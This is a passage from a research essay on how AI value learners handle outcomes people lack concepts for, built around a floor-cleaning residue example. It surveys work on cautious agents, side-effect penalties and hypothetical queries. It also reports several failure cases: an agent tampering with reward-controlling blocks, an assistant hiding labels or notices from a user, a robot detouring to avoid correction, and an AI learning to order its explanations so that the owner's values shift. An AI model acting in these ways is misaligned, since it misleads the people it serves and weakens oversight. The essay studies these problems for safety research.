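In the last row, the AI treats spraying as normal and sees scrubbing as a risk, because scrubbing would make the floor 0.2 worse if the residue is harmless. The AI's choice no longer depends on which action it treats as normal if it compares each option with the best one available under the same hypothesis. It then scrubs, since it can lose at most 0.2 by scrubbing and 0.8 by spraying. But if it also considers that the residue's value, w, could be 1,000, scrubbing could lose 1,000.2, so it sprays.

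Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for judging outcomes. If the starting state is given a value of zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In their tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour from training, probably because the test maps looked much like the training map. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the cautious policy as one that prefers states whose possible rewards have low variance. Such a policy penalises unexpectedly high rewards as well as unexpectedly low ones. The hypothesis w = 1,000 at probability 0.001 raises the variance of spraying from 0.09 to about 999, so this planner would avoid spraying mainly because of the small chance that its reward is very high.

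For unmodelled outcomes, the main weakness of inverse reward design is that its assumption about the designer fails when her environment contains features she doesn't know about. The method does handle features that were absent from that environment. If the household already had the spray when the owner wrote her goal, the method would take her zero as evidence that she doesn't mind residue, even if she had never heard of it. To avoid this, the AI would need a model of her beliefs, like the one Lang and Forré propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic designer errors to future work.

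### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An AI would be safer if it could avoid a harmful outcome without anyone listing the features that make it harmful. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that an idealised agent can do this. Their agent is uncertain about the whole world, including which events lead to reward.

The agent considers a huge set of world models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and its rewards, which range from 0 to 1. It updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold b, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. With b = 0.95, for example, the models it ignores have a combined probability of less than 5%.

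An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person. Before each action, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the action if this amount exceeds the worst case for the agent's best plan by more than a random margin, or if none of the agent's plans has a worst case above zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

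Their main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Consider a world model that matches the true world exactly until E happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Let D be the prior probability of this doom model. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − b)/D.

The proof works because the doom model and the true model predict the same things until E happens, so any earlier observation counts equally against both. If b is high enough, the doom model will probably stay in the set the agent considers, and any plan that triggers E now will have a worst case of zero. The agent therefore does something else or lets the mentor decide.

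In the kitchen, E could be the first use of a spray that leaves a residue. To avoid the spray, the agent doesn't need to be told that residues exist or can be dangerous. It only needs one model that predicts that everything goes wrong after the first spraying. An owner who lacks the concept of a residue could benefit from such an agent, as long as she only ever scrubs and never sprays.

The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. These models must also include a doom model for E, so some program with fixed limits on time and memory must be able to recognise E from the agent's history. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives always exceed some small positive number. Their agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models, although they hope that practical approximations will keep some of its safety.

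The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If D is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires a b of 0.99999999. Starting with a long period under the mentor's control would help by making the agent more confident in the true model, but it wouldn't change how plausible the doom model is relative to the true one.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee also depends on whether an event has happened before. If the owner acts as the mentor, she may well spray the floor herself, since she thinks a sprayed floor is better. Once she has, the theorem no longer applies to spraying. An agent that joined a household where people had sprayed for years would also have no reason to treat spraying as new. It might even learn to spray more reliably than the owner, because she would rate it highly for doing so.

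Cohen and Hutter give an example of an agent improving on its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could act on any pattern it was at least 99% sure of, and that people often miss such patterns. Acting on them would make the agent more useful than an imitator, but the agent could also exploit patterns in flawed human ratings.

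### Waiting for the owner's answer

The AI's problem changes if it will learn w later. Suppose it has to clean the floor ten times, and after the first cleaning the owner will find out about the residue and tell the AI the value of w. As before, w is 0 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The table gives the expected total for the ten cleanings if the AI makes the best choices it can after the first one.

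| Situation | Spray first | Scrub first |
|---|---|---|
| She reveals w, and the residue never comes off | 9.00 | 9.62 |
| She reveals w, and the residue wears off before the next cleaning | 9.72 | 9.62 |
| She never reveals w | 9.00 | 8.90 |

The AI should scrub first only in the top row. It doesn't need to be risk-averse to decide this. If the residue is permanent, spraying gives up the chance to act on her answer, and that chance is worth more than the 0.1 that spraying gains on average at the first cleaning.

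Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study this kind of situation as an assistance game. The AI starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. At a random time t, the human tells it the true one, and from then on it follows the best policy for that function. Until then, it learns nothing about the reward. Turner and colleagues prove that the AI should choose its early actions to maximise the expected value of

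R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1)R̄(s_(t−1)) + γ^t V̄(s_t).

Here sᵢ is the state at step i, γ discounts later rewards, and R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions. V̄(s) is how much the AI could achieve from state s once it knew which function was right, averaged over the same functions. The AI therefore balances reward now against its ability to pursue whatever goal it is given later.

Planning under hidden information is usually very hard to compute. But if the human reveals the goal with the same probability p at each step, the AI can solve the problem as an ordinary planning task. It maximises (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s), with later steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. The sooner the AI expects to learn the goal, the more it should care about staying able to pursue different goals.

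Turner and colleagues used the game to evaluate an older method, attainable utility preservation. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes the method as rewarding the AI for its task and penalising it for changing its ability to do other tasks. For each of N extra goals, let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the AI could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s. The AI's modified reward is then

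R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra goals can be random. Pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it affects many possible goals, so the penalty discourages it without any mention of crates.

The method was tested in two small grid worlds. In one, the AI could reach its target quickly by pushing a crate into a corner. In the other, it could bump into a person walking back and forth. The true goal was revealed after ten of the twenty steps, and the cautious AI was compared with one that had pursued only its original goal.

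Across 1,000 random true goals, the cautious AI did better on 78% in the crate world but only 49% in the world with the person. Its average advantage in the second world was still slightly positive, and the researchers don't know why the two results differ. When the true goal was to reach the target without the side effect, the cautious AI was ahead by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds. When the researchers reversed that goal, it was behind by only 2 and 20 points. So it could still pursue either a goal or its opposite, which is useful if the designers might have got the sign wrong.

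These results are encouraging for unmodelled outcomes because the extra goals refer to states in the AI's model, so the AI can preserve something that the owner has no concept for. But random goals don't distinguish what matters from what doesn't. A random goal over every detail of a kitchen is as likely to be about the exact arrangement of bacteria on the floor as about the child's health, and scrubbing the floor permanently destroys that arrangement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the right distribution over goals is hard to specify.

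An AI that keeps its own options open could also be harder to control. It may gain resources that people need, or stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. Turner and colleagues warn about this, and suggest that an AI might also wander too far away for people to correct it. This hardly matters for a household robot, but it is a serious objection to telling a very capable AI to maximise V̄.

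The AI must also have a reason not to avoid the human's feedback. Arbital describes a delivery robot that is 60% confident that its user wants a parcel taken home and 40% confident that he wants it at his office. If the robot maximises its current best guess, it may take a detour around the restaurant where he is eating lunch, because he might see it and redirect it to the office, which scores badly under that guess. One solution is to define the robot's goal as the user's true preferences, which stay the same while its beliefs about them change. Feedback then has value because it helps the robot do what he wants. Turner and colleagues' game defines the AI's goal this way.

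The game also fixes the reward function at the start, so it excludes cases like the harmless film, where the owner may not have decided on w yet, and the placid household, where the AI's own action would influence her answer.

The essay *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (August 2026) proposes a way to keep moral options open for humanity as a whole. An AI would preserve the people and institutions needed for moral thinking to continue, rather than aim at a final account of the good. It would also guarantee a minimum level of welfare to everyone whose welfare already matters. Within those limits, it would keep a wide range of possible value systems and change their probabilities only as much as new moral evidence required. The welfare minimum is a sensible defence against an extreme hypothesis that dominates the average. However, somebody has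 to define welfare, and a definition in today's concepts may not cover the placid household.

### What caution needs and what it costs

None of these rules helps an AI whose hypotheses leave out the relevant feature, like the learner that considers only cleanliness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to work unless its prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. In their example, if the designer describes terrain by its colour, the robot may have no reward function that penalises only lava.

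The same limitation applies to a common way of measuring reward uncertainty in language models. Developers can train several reward models on the same human comparisons and lower the score of any answer on which the models disagree. This helps if the models disagree where the data leave the reward uncertain. But if five models learn from the owner's ratings of floors, all of them may set w close to zero, as a single model can, and the AI will treat the residue's value as known. Developers would have to deliberately make the models disagree, for instance by searching for reward functions that fit the ratings equally well but assign very different values to the residue.

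An AI with too many hypotheses has the opposite problem, because nearly every outcome is new in some respect. Scrubbing might leave microscopic scratches, raise dust and dampen the wood, while spraying leaves a residue and fumes. If the AI thinks each of the five effects might be worth −1, the worst case is −2.2 for scrubbing and −1.0 for spraying, so it sprays. If it then counts the residue as three separate compounds, each of which might be worth −1, the worst case for spraying falls to −3.0 and it scrubs. The decision depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world. If there is no limit to how bad an unfamiliar effect might be, every action has an unlimited worst case and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

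People have a rough sense of which new features are likely to matter. They worry more about an unknown chemical near a child than about an unfamiliar pattern of dust. A value learner could pick up much of this from human behaviour, as in the example of the chopping board and the rinsed glasses. But it would then depend on human judgement about which kinds of novelty are dangerous, so it could miss the dangers people haven't thought of, which are the ones it was supposed to guard against.

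Doing nothing isn't neutral either, since an unwashed floor may grow a mould whose effects the owner knows nothing about. Attainable utility preservation compares every action with doing nothing, and a robot that gives its starting state a value of zero treats staying put as safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent likewise has no special reason to avoid harms that are already part of ordinary life. If such an agent had worked in a house with lead paint before people knew that the paint harmed children, it might have seen stripping the walls as dangerous and unprecedented. An AI that knows more than its owner will often foresee harm from things she has always done, but caution about new actions gives it no reason to stop them.

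Caution also means missing new benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Before surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, operating on an unconscious patient was nearly unprecedented, and some patients died from the drug. A sufficiently pessimistic AI mentored by those surgeons would have kept operating on conscious patients.

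How much this matters depends on what the AI does and how easily people can undo it. An AI that scrubs a floor it could have sprayed leaves the owner 0.1 worse off on average, a small loss if spraying might poison her child. A medical AI that refuses every unfamiliar treatment could cause far more deaths than it prevents. A cautious AI that never learns w keeps incurring these losses at every decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the AI's uncertainty to ask the designer further questions will be key.

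## Asking people about possibilities they lack, and teaching them

An AI that can ask the owner about the residue before it cleans doesn't have to guess w. As before, w is 0 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so spraying without asking has an expected value of 0.9. If the owner's answer is always right, the AI sprays when she doesn't mind the residue and scrubs when she does, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. Asking therefore adds 0.08, and the AI should ask if the owner's lost time and annoyance amount to less than that.

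More generally, let p be the probability that w is −1. A reliable answer is worth 0.8p if p is below 0.2 and 0.2(1 − p) if p is above it. The value peaks at p = 0.2, where the AI would otherwise be indifferent between spraying and scrubbing. If each question reduces utility by 0.01, the AI should ask only when p is between 0.0125 and 0.95. This rule would prevent what Soares feared, an AI spending its first week on wind patterns, but only if the AI can tell in advance that wind patterns are unlikely to matter. An answer the AI can reuse is worth more. Over fifty cleanings, the answer about residue would be worth 4, which could justify a long explanation of what residue is.

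Suppose instead that her answer is right with probability r, whatever w is. Acting on it is worth 0.72 + 0.26r, which exceeds 0.9 only if r is above about 0.69. Below that, the AI should ignore her answer and spray, so asking would waste her time.

If she lacks the concept of residue, her mistakes won't be random. When the AI asks about a sprayed floor, she looks at it and says it's fine whether w is 0 or −1, so her answer gives no information about w. But an AI that believes her answers are 95% accurate will lower its probability of harm from 10% to 0.6% and spray with more confidence. Her answer helps only if she understands the question as the AI means it, and if her answer reflects her values rather than the way the AI explained the residue.

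### Questions about imagined outcomes

An AI can ask about an outcome without causing it first. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem to illustrate why it should ask about unusual outcomes. Someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to redirect harm onto a bystander agree about what to do when one of the tracks is empty. To find out which kind of person the user is, the AI has to describe a case in which several people are on the trolley's current track and one is on the other. Such cases almost never occur, so the AI must make them up.

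Their method, ReQueST, first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment works. It then composes imaginary sequences of events, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. Only then does the AI act. Each imaginary sequence τ maximises

J(τ) + λ log P(τ),

where P(τ) is how likely the sequence is under the learned model of the environment, and J measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J.

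| J rewards sequences with | What the user's labels can show |
|---|---|
| The most disagreement among the networks | Which network is right |
| The highest predicted reward | Whether the networks mistake bad behaviour for good |
| The lowest predicted reward | Whether the networks have the right idea of danger |
| The greatest distance from earlier sequences | What the earlier questions missed |

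The constant λ sets how realistic the sequences must be. With λ = 0, the AI can ask about things that could never happen, and the user may not understand what she is looking at. With a very high λ, it never asks about anything unusual. The best setting depended on the task. A car-racing game needed realistic sequences, but in a navigation task the AI needed to imagine the agent in places it couldn't reach in training.

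The navigation task had a trap in one corner, which the agent rarely came near during training. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that could ask only about things they had done learned about none of the unsafe positions and failed 75% of the time. But the users in these experiments were programs that always gave the correct label.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, which gave the AI enough footage to learn to generate its own videos. Contractors then spent another 10 hours labelling 700 short clips by drawing curves that showed how good each moment was. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than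 standard reinforcement learning, and all of them were the contractors' own mistakes. The agent collected two apples on average. A standard agent learned to collect all three, but only after falling more than 900 times.

In a variant, two blocks in the arena controlled the reward signal, and the agent was supposed to leave them alone. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which set its reward permanently high, and collected hardly any apples; only the ReQueST agents did the task.

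These are early results in small environments, and better video would not remove the method's main limitation for unmodelled outcomes. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise unsafe states, but warn that this may be too strong an assumption for future systems, which may tamper with things in ways that nobody can recognise. The assumption already fails in the kitchen example, because the owner will label even a perfect video of a sprayed floor as good. Like elicitation, the method works only if the AI traces the outcome forward to a consequence she has a concept for, such as the toddler's illness the next day.

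The AI must also think to ask about the residue. Networks trained on the owner's past ratings may all put w near zero, in which case they won't disagree, and the first version of J won't prompt a question. The last version is more promising because it measures novelty in the AI's own description of the world, regardless of the reward the networks predict. But it can't distinguish a poisonous residue from an unfamiliar pattern of dust.

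### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot can sometimes detect from people's behaviour that its list of features they might care about is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a robot arm that carries a cup across a room. Its user keeps pushing the arm down because she wants the cup close to the table, but distance from the table isn't on the robot's list. Most methods would pick the available explanation that best fits her pushes, even if it fits them badly.

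The robot in this study also estimates β, which measures how consistently a person acts on her values. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but this robot infers it together with her values. If β is low for every set of values the robot can represent, none of them explains what she is doing. The robot can then give her input less weight or ask what it has missed.

Suppose the learner in the kitchen example has only one feature, cleanliness, and assumes that more of it is better. The table compares an owner who knows about the residue with one who doesn't, when w is −1 and the owner's real β is 5.

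| Does the owner know about the residue? | How often she picks the sprayed floor | Estimated β | Sign of a missing feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2% | 0 | Yes |
| No | 73% | 5 | No |

The informed owner keeps choosing the floor that the learner thinks is worse, so the learner can only conclude that she is choosing at random or that it is missing something. The uninformed owner behaves exactly as the learner expects. The check therefore works only with the informed owner, although the uninformed owner is the case that matters for unmodelled outcomes.

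It can also fail in the first case. Bobu and colleagues tested it only on movement tasks with a few possible features. They point out that a more flexible model can explain almost any single correction fairly well and may treat the rest as noise. The robot would then need many more corrections to detect that no explanation fits them all.

Once the robot knows that it lacks a feature, the user can teach it that feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) do this with "feature traces" in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, the user moves its arm from directly above the laptop to somewhere she is comfortable with. She doesn't have to give any numbers because the robot assumes that the feature gets weaker at every step, so a trace of 20 positions gives 190 pairwise comparisons. When the robot already knew some of the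 features, learning the missing one this way produced a reward function that generalized better to new situations than training a neural network on everything at once. The results were less clear when beginners taught all the features in a simulator.

An earlier paper on the same method, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), says it is fair to assume that the user knows which aspect of the task she was correcting. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, make a similar assumption about an expert. Their agent starts out unaware of some factors that determine whether it succeeds, and learns of them partly from the expert's advice. It keeps what it has learned when it adds a factor, and Innes and Lascarides prove that it ends up behaving nearly optimally.

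In all these methods, the human has a concept that the machine lacks. An owner who has never heard of residue will not push the robot's arm away from the spray bottle or mention residue in her advice. But feature traces might also work in the opposite direction. The AI could show her a series of surfaces with less and less residue, starting from one so heavily coated that she can feel it, until she can tell what they have in common.

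### Goals that appear during a conversation

The assistance games described so far assume that the human's reward function exists from the start and never changes. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Their open-universe assistance games replace the fixed reward function with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow and shrink during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. For example, a shopper may first ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and only mention that it must contain no dairy when the assistant asks.

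Nobody can solve such a game exactly, so Ma and colleagues approximate the solution with a method called GOOD. A language model proposes sets of goals that the user might have, drops those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest. One version ranks them by comparing two sets at a time and counting each set's wins and losses. The assistant then acts on the most likely goals or asks about the doubtful ones.

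They tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the pairwise comparisons found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked 59–63% of the time. When the method had to generate the candidates itself, its accuracy fell to 33%, slightly below the 37% of a model that simply answered the questions. These models were much better at recognising the right hypothesis than at coming up with it.

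In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, though it cost slightly more. Language models played the users and did most of the grading. In a small check, human graders' scores for the assistants' actions correlated with the model's at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the household robot.

GOOD can propose goals that the user never mentioned, so an assistant with a good model of chemistry might suggest "no toxic residue within a toddler's reach" to its owner. She could accept that goal if she knows what the words mean. But a simple count of satisfied goals gives a ban on poison the same weight as a preference for lemon scent. And if her goals can change in response to what the assistant says, an assistant that maximises the count has a reason to talk her into goals that are easy to satisfy.

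### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a rare chance to test whether people can learn concepts that only a machine has. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players didn't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

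They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal numbers. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and one it had rejected, and looked for a direction v that separated them. The direction had to satisfy v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal numbers at that step in the chosen and rejected lines.

Most directions found this way are useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then played better in new positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept the concepts more typical of AlphaZero's.

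The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each saw only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this type of puzzle.

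The grandmaster study is still the best evidence that a person can learn a machine's concept from examples, without anyone putting it into words. The grandmasters' task was easier than the owner's in one important respect, because they already wanted to win and a new concept was useful to them if it helped. They didn't have to decide whether they cared about the concept for its own sake, but the AI needs to know whether the owner cares about the residue in that way. The study measured understanding, and an owner who understood residue perfectly would still have to work out how much she minded it.

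There may be many such concepts to teach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another chess program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Part of the drop may be because the deeper layers prepare the program's choice of move.

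### New words for a machine's concepts

People often name a concept once they need it regularly. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and AIs should also name each other's concepts. One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express almost anything. The paper accepts that this may be true of any concept, but replies that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. For a value learner, the objection seems stronger than the reply, because an owner who has to judge the residue only once can manage with a long description. A short name would help more if she had to give instructions about residue every day.

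Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to create such words. They added a made-up word to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Each training example used the word to request a particular kind of answer, such as a very short or flattering one, and then gave an answer of that kind. For seven simple concepts, using the new word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and those in the examples.

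The model could also describe what its new words meant, without being trained to. It explained a word for deliberately wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues tested such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions worked nearly as well as the words on average (83%), but much less well for a word that made the model overuse "like" (32%, compared with 103% for the word itself). The best one-word synonyms reached only 39%.

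The model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers, though no English speaker would use it in that sense. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. If an AI explained residue to the owner in words like these, a second AI might confirm that the explanation was accurate even though she had misunderstood it completely.

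These experiments mostly used concepts that people already have, because the researchers had to recognise the right behaviour to measure it. Machines also have trouble with people's new words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites an earlier finding that replacing a single word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation quality.

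A conversation may be more useful than a word or a set of examples for teaching someone a new concept. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach its users, tracking what they understand and adjusting its explanations. They hope that people could learn superhuman concepts this way. They say the approach is less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model may be deceptive, and that it is hard to evaluate because the user's responses are part of the method.

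### How the explanation shapes the answer

The main objection to teaching the owner is that whoever explains the new concept also influences what she decides about it. A teacher who knows exactly what she understands and what worries her can use that knowledge to persuade her as well as to explain the concept clearly.

This can happen even if everything the AI says is true. With the harmless film, the owner settled on an α of 0.6 if she heard about industrial chemicals first, and on 0.95 if she heard about traces of soap and wax first. Suppose designers reward the AI according to the values she holds after the explanation. The first order then leads to a scrubbed floor worth 0.8, and the second to a sprayed floor worth 0.95. The AI scores higher if it mentions the soap and wax first, so it learns to do that, even if it has no other reason to favor the spray.

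The AI can't avoid influencing her. If it says nothing, she keeps a model in which the sprayed floor is simply cleaner. It can't tell her everything either, because her patience is limited and it has to choose what to say first. Designers can try to control whether the AI gains anything by steering her, and whether anybody would notice the steering.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

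Even an assistant that shares the human's goals perfectly can have reasons to limit what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* for assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. An action interferes with her observations if another available action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if somebody could produce the second from the first alone, for instance by blurring it.

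Interference can be a way to communicate. Suppose an AI can't speak to a homeowner but controls the camera feed from her kitchen to her phone, and it detects a gas leak that the camera doesn't show. If they have agreed that a blank screen means danger, the AI tells her more by switching off the feed than by showing the picture. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best possible strategies sometimes require such actions. They also prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference if we judge the AI's whole policy instead of its separate actions. Judged this way, the blank screen isn't really a loss of information, because the AI uses it only when there is a leak.

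An AI may also hide something to find out what the human likes. Say the owner is choosing between a matt and a glossy polish, and a notice says that the matt one is out of date. She'll buy the glossy one whatever her taste, so the AI can't learn her taste from her choice. If the AI hides the notice, she may get a bad tin of polish, but the AI learns which kind to order for years to come. This incentive arises when she chooses whatever seems best at that moment. Emmons and colleagues prove that it disappears if she plays optimally, taking into account what the AI will learn from her choice, or if she can tell the AI what she prefers.

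The last incentive comes from human error. Under Boltzmann rationality, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Suppose one floor cleaner is better than another by 1.0 on average, and the label would reveal whether the true difference is 0.5 or 1.5, which are equally likely. A person with β = 5 picks the worse cleaner 0.7% of the time without the label and 3.8% of the time with it. The label can't improve her choice, because the same cleaner is better either way, so an AI whose objective is for her to choose well will cover the label.

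In an experimental model, the incentive to interfere grew with the amount of information that only the assistant had. This is a bad sign for value learners with richer world models, because they will often have a lot of information that their users lack.

In these results, the human is best protected by being able to state her preferences, but that works only for preferences she can express. The owner can't tell the AI what she thinks of residue until she knows what residue is. Emmons and colleagues also show that if she knows the AI's policy and how the game works, she can form accurate probabilities even when the AI interferes, so she'll be less certain but not systematically misled. But someone whose model has no state for "residue on the floor" can't assign that state a probability. The games also fix the human's reward function at the start, so they don't cover an assistant whose explanation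 changes what she wants.

### Checking an explanation

Designers could test what the owner understands separately from what she decides. The grandmasters' final puzzles tested understanding on new examples, and the AI could similarly ask the owner to predict which surfaces will carry residue and what will happen to a child who touches them. These questions have right answers, so designers could reward the AI for how well she does on them, with none of its reward depending on whether she then approves of the spray. The AI would then have no reason to mention the soap first. However, somebody still has to decide what belongs in the test. If the questions are only about shine and thickness, she can get full marks without learning that the residue is poisonous.

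Two AIs could help to fill such gaps by arguing, one for spraying and the other for scrubbing, with each pointing out what the other had left out. If the first described the residue as a thin protective layer, the second could mention the toddler. Rahtz and colleagues cite debate between AIs as one technique that might extend human oversight to dangers people can't recognise on their own. Debate should work best when an omitted fact is easy to grasp once mentioned, as it is here. It will work less well if the two AIs are copies of one system and share its blind spots, or if the owner can't follow the dispute and sides with the more confident speaker. With the harmless film, she might agree with whichever AI she heard last, even if both were completely honest.

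The AI can also explain the film in several ways and in different orders to check how much her answer, α, changes. If every version leads to an α above 0.8, the AI can spray without settling the exact figure. If some versions lead to 0.6 and others to 0.95, her answer depends on the explanation, and the AI shouldn't report either figure as her considered view. It could show her both explanations, tell her that people tend to decide differently depending on which they hear first, and let her choose.

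This test is hard to run on one person, because she can't forget the first explanation before she hears the second. Researchers could instead give different explanations to randomly chosen groups of owners and compare their answers. That would show how strongly the wording influences people in general, and designers could throw out the explanations with the most extreme effects. But the comparison wouldn't show what a particular owner would have said after hearing the other explanation. The AI could try to predict that from its model of her, but it would then be relying on its own opinion of her values again.

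A stable answer can also be wrong. If every version leaves out the toddler, the owner will consistently say that she doesn't mind the residue, and her consistency will make the AI more confident. Rewording can't expose an influence that all the versions share, such as a residue that has already made her more placid.
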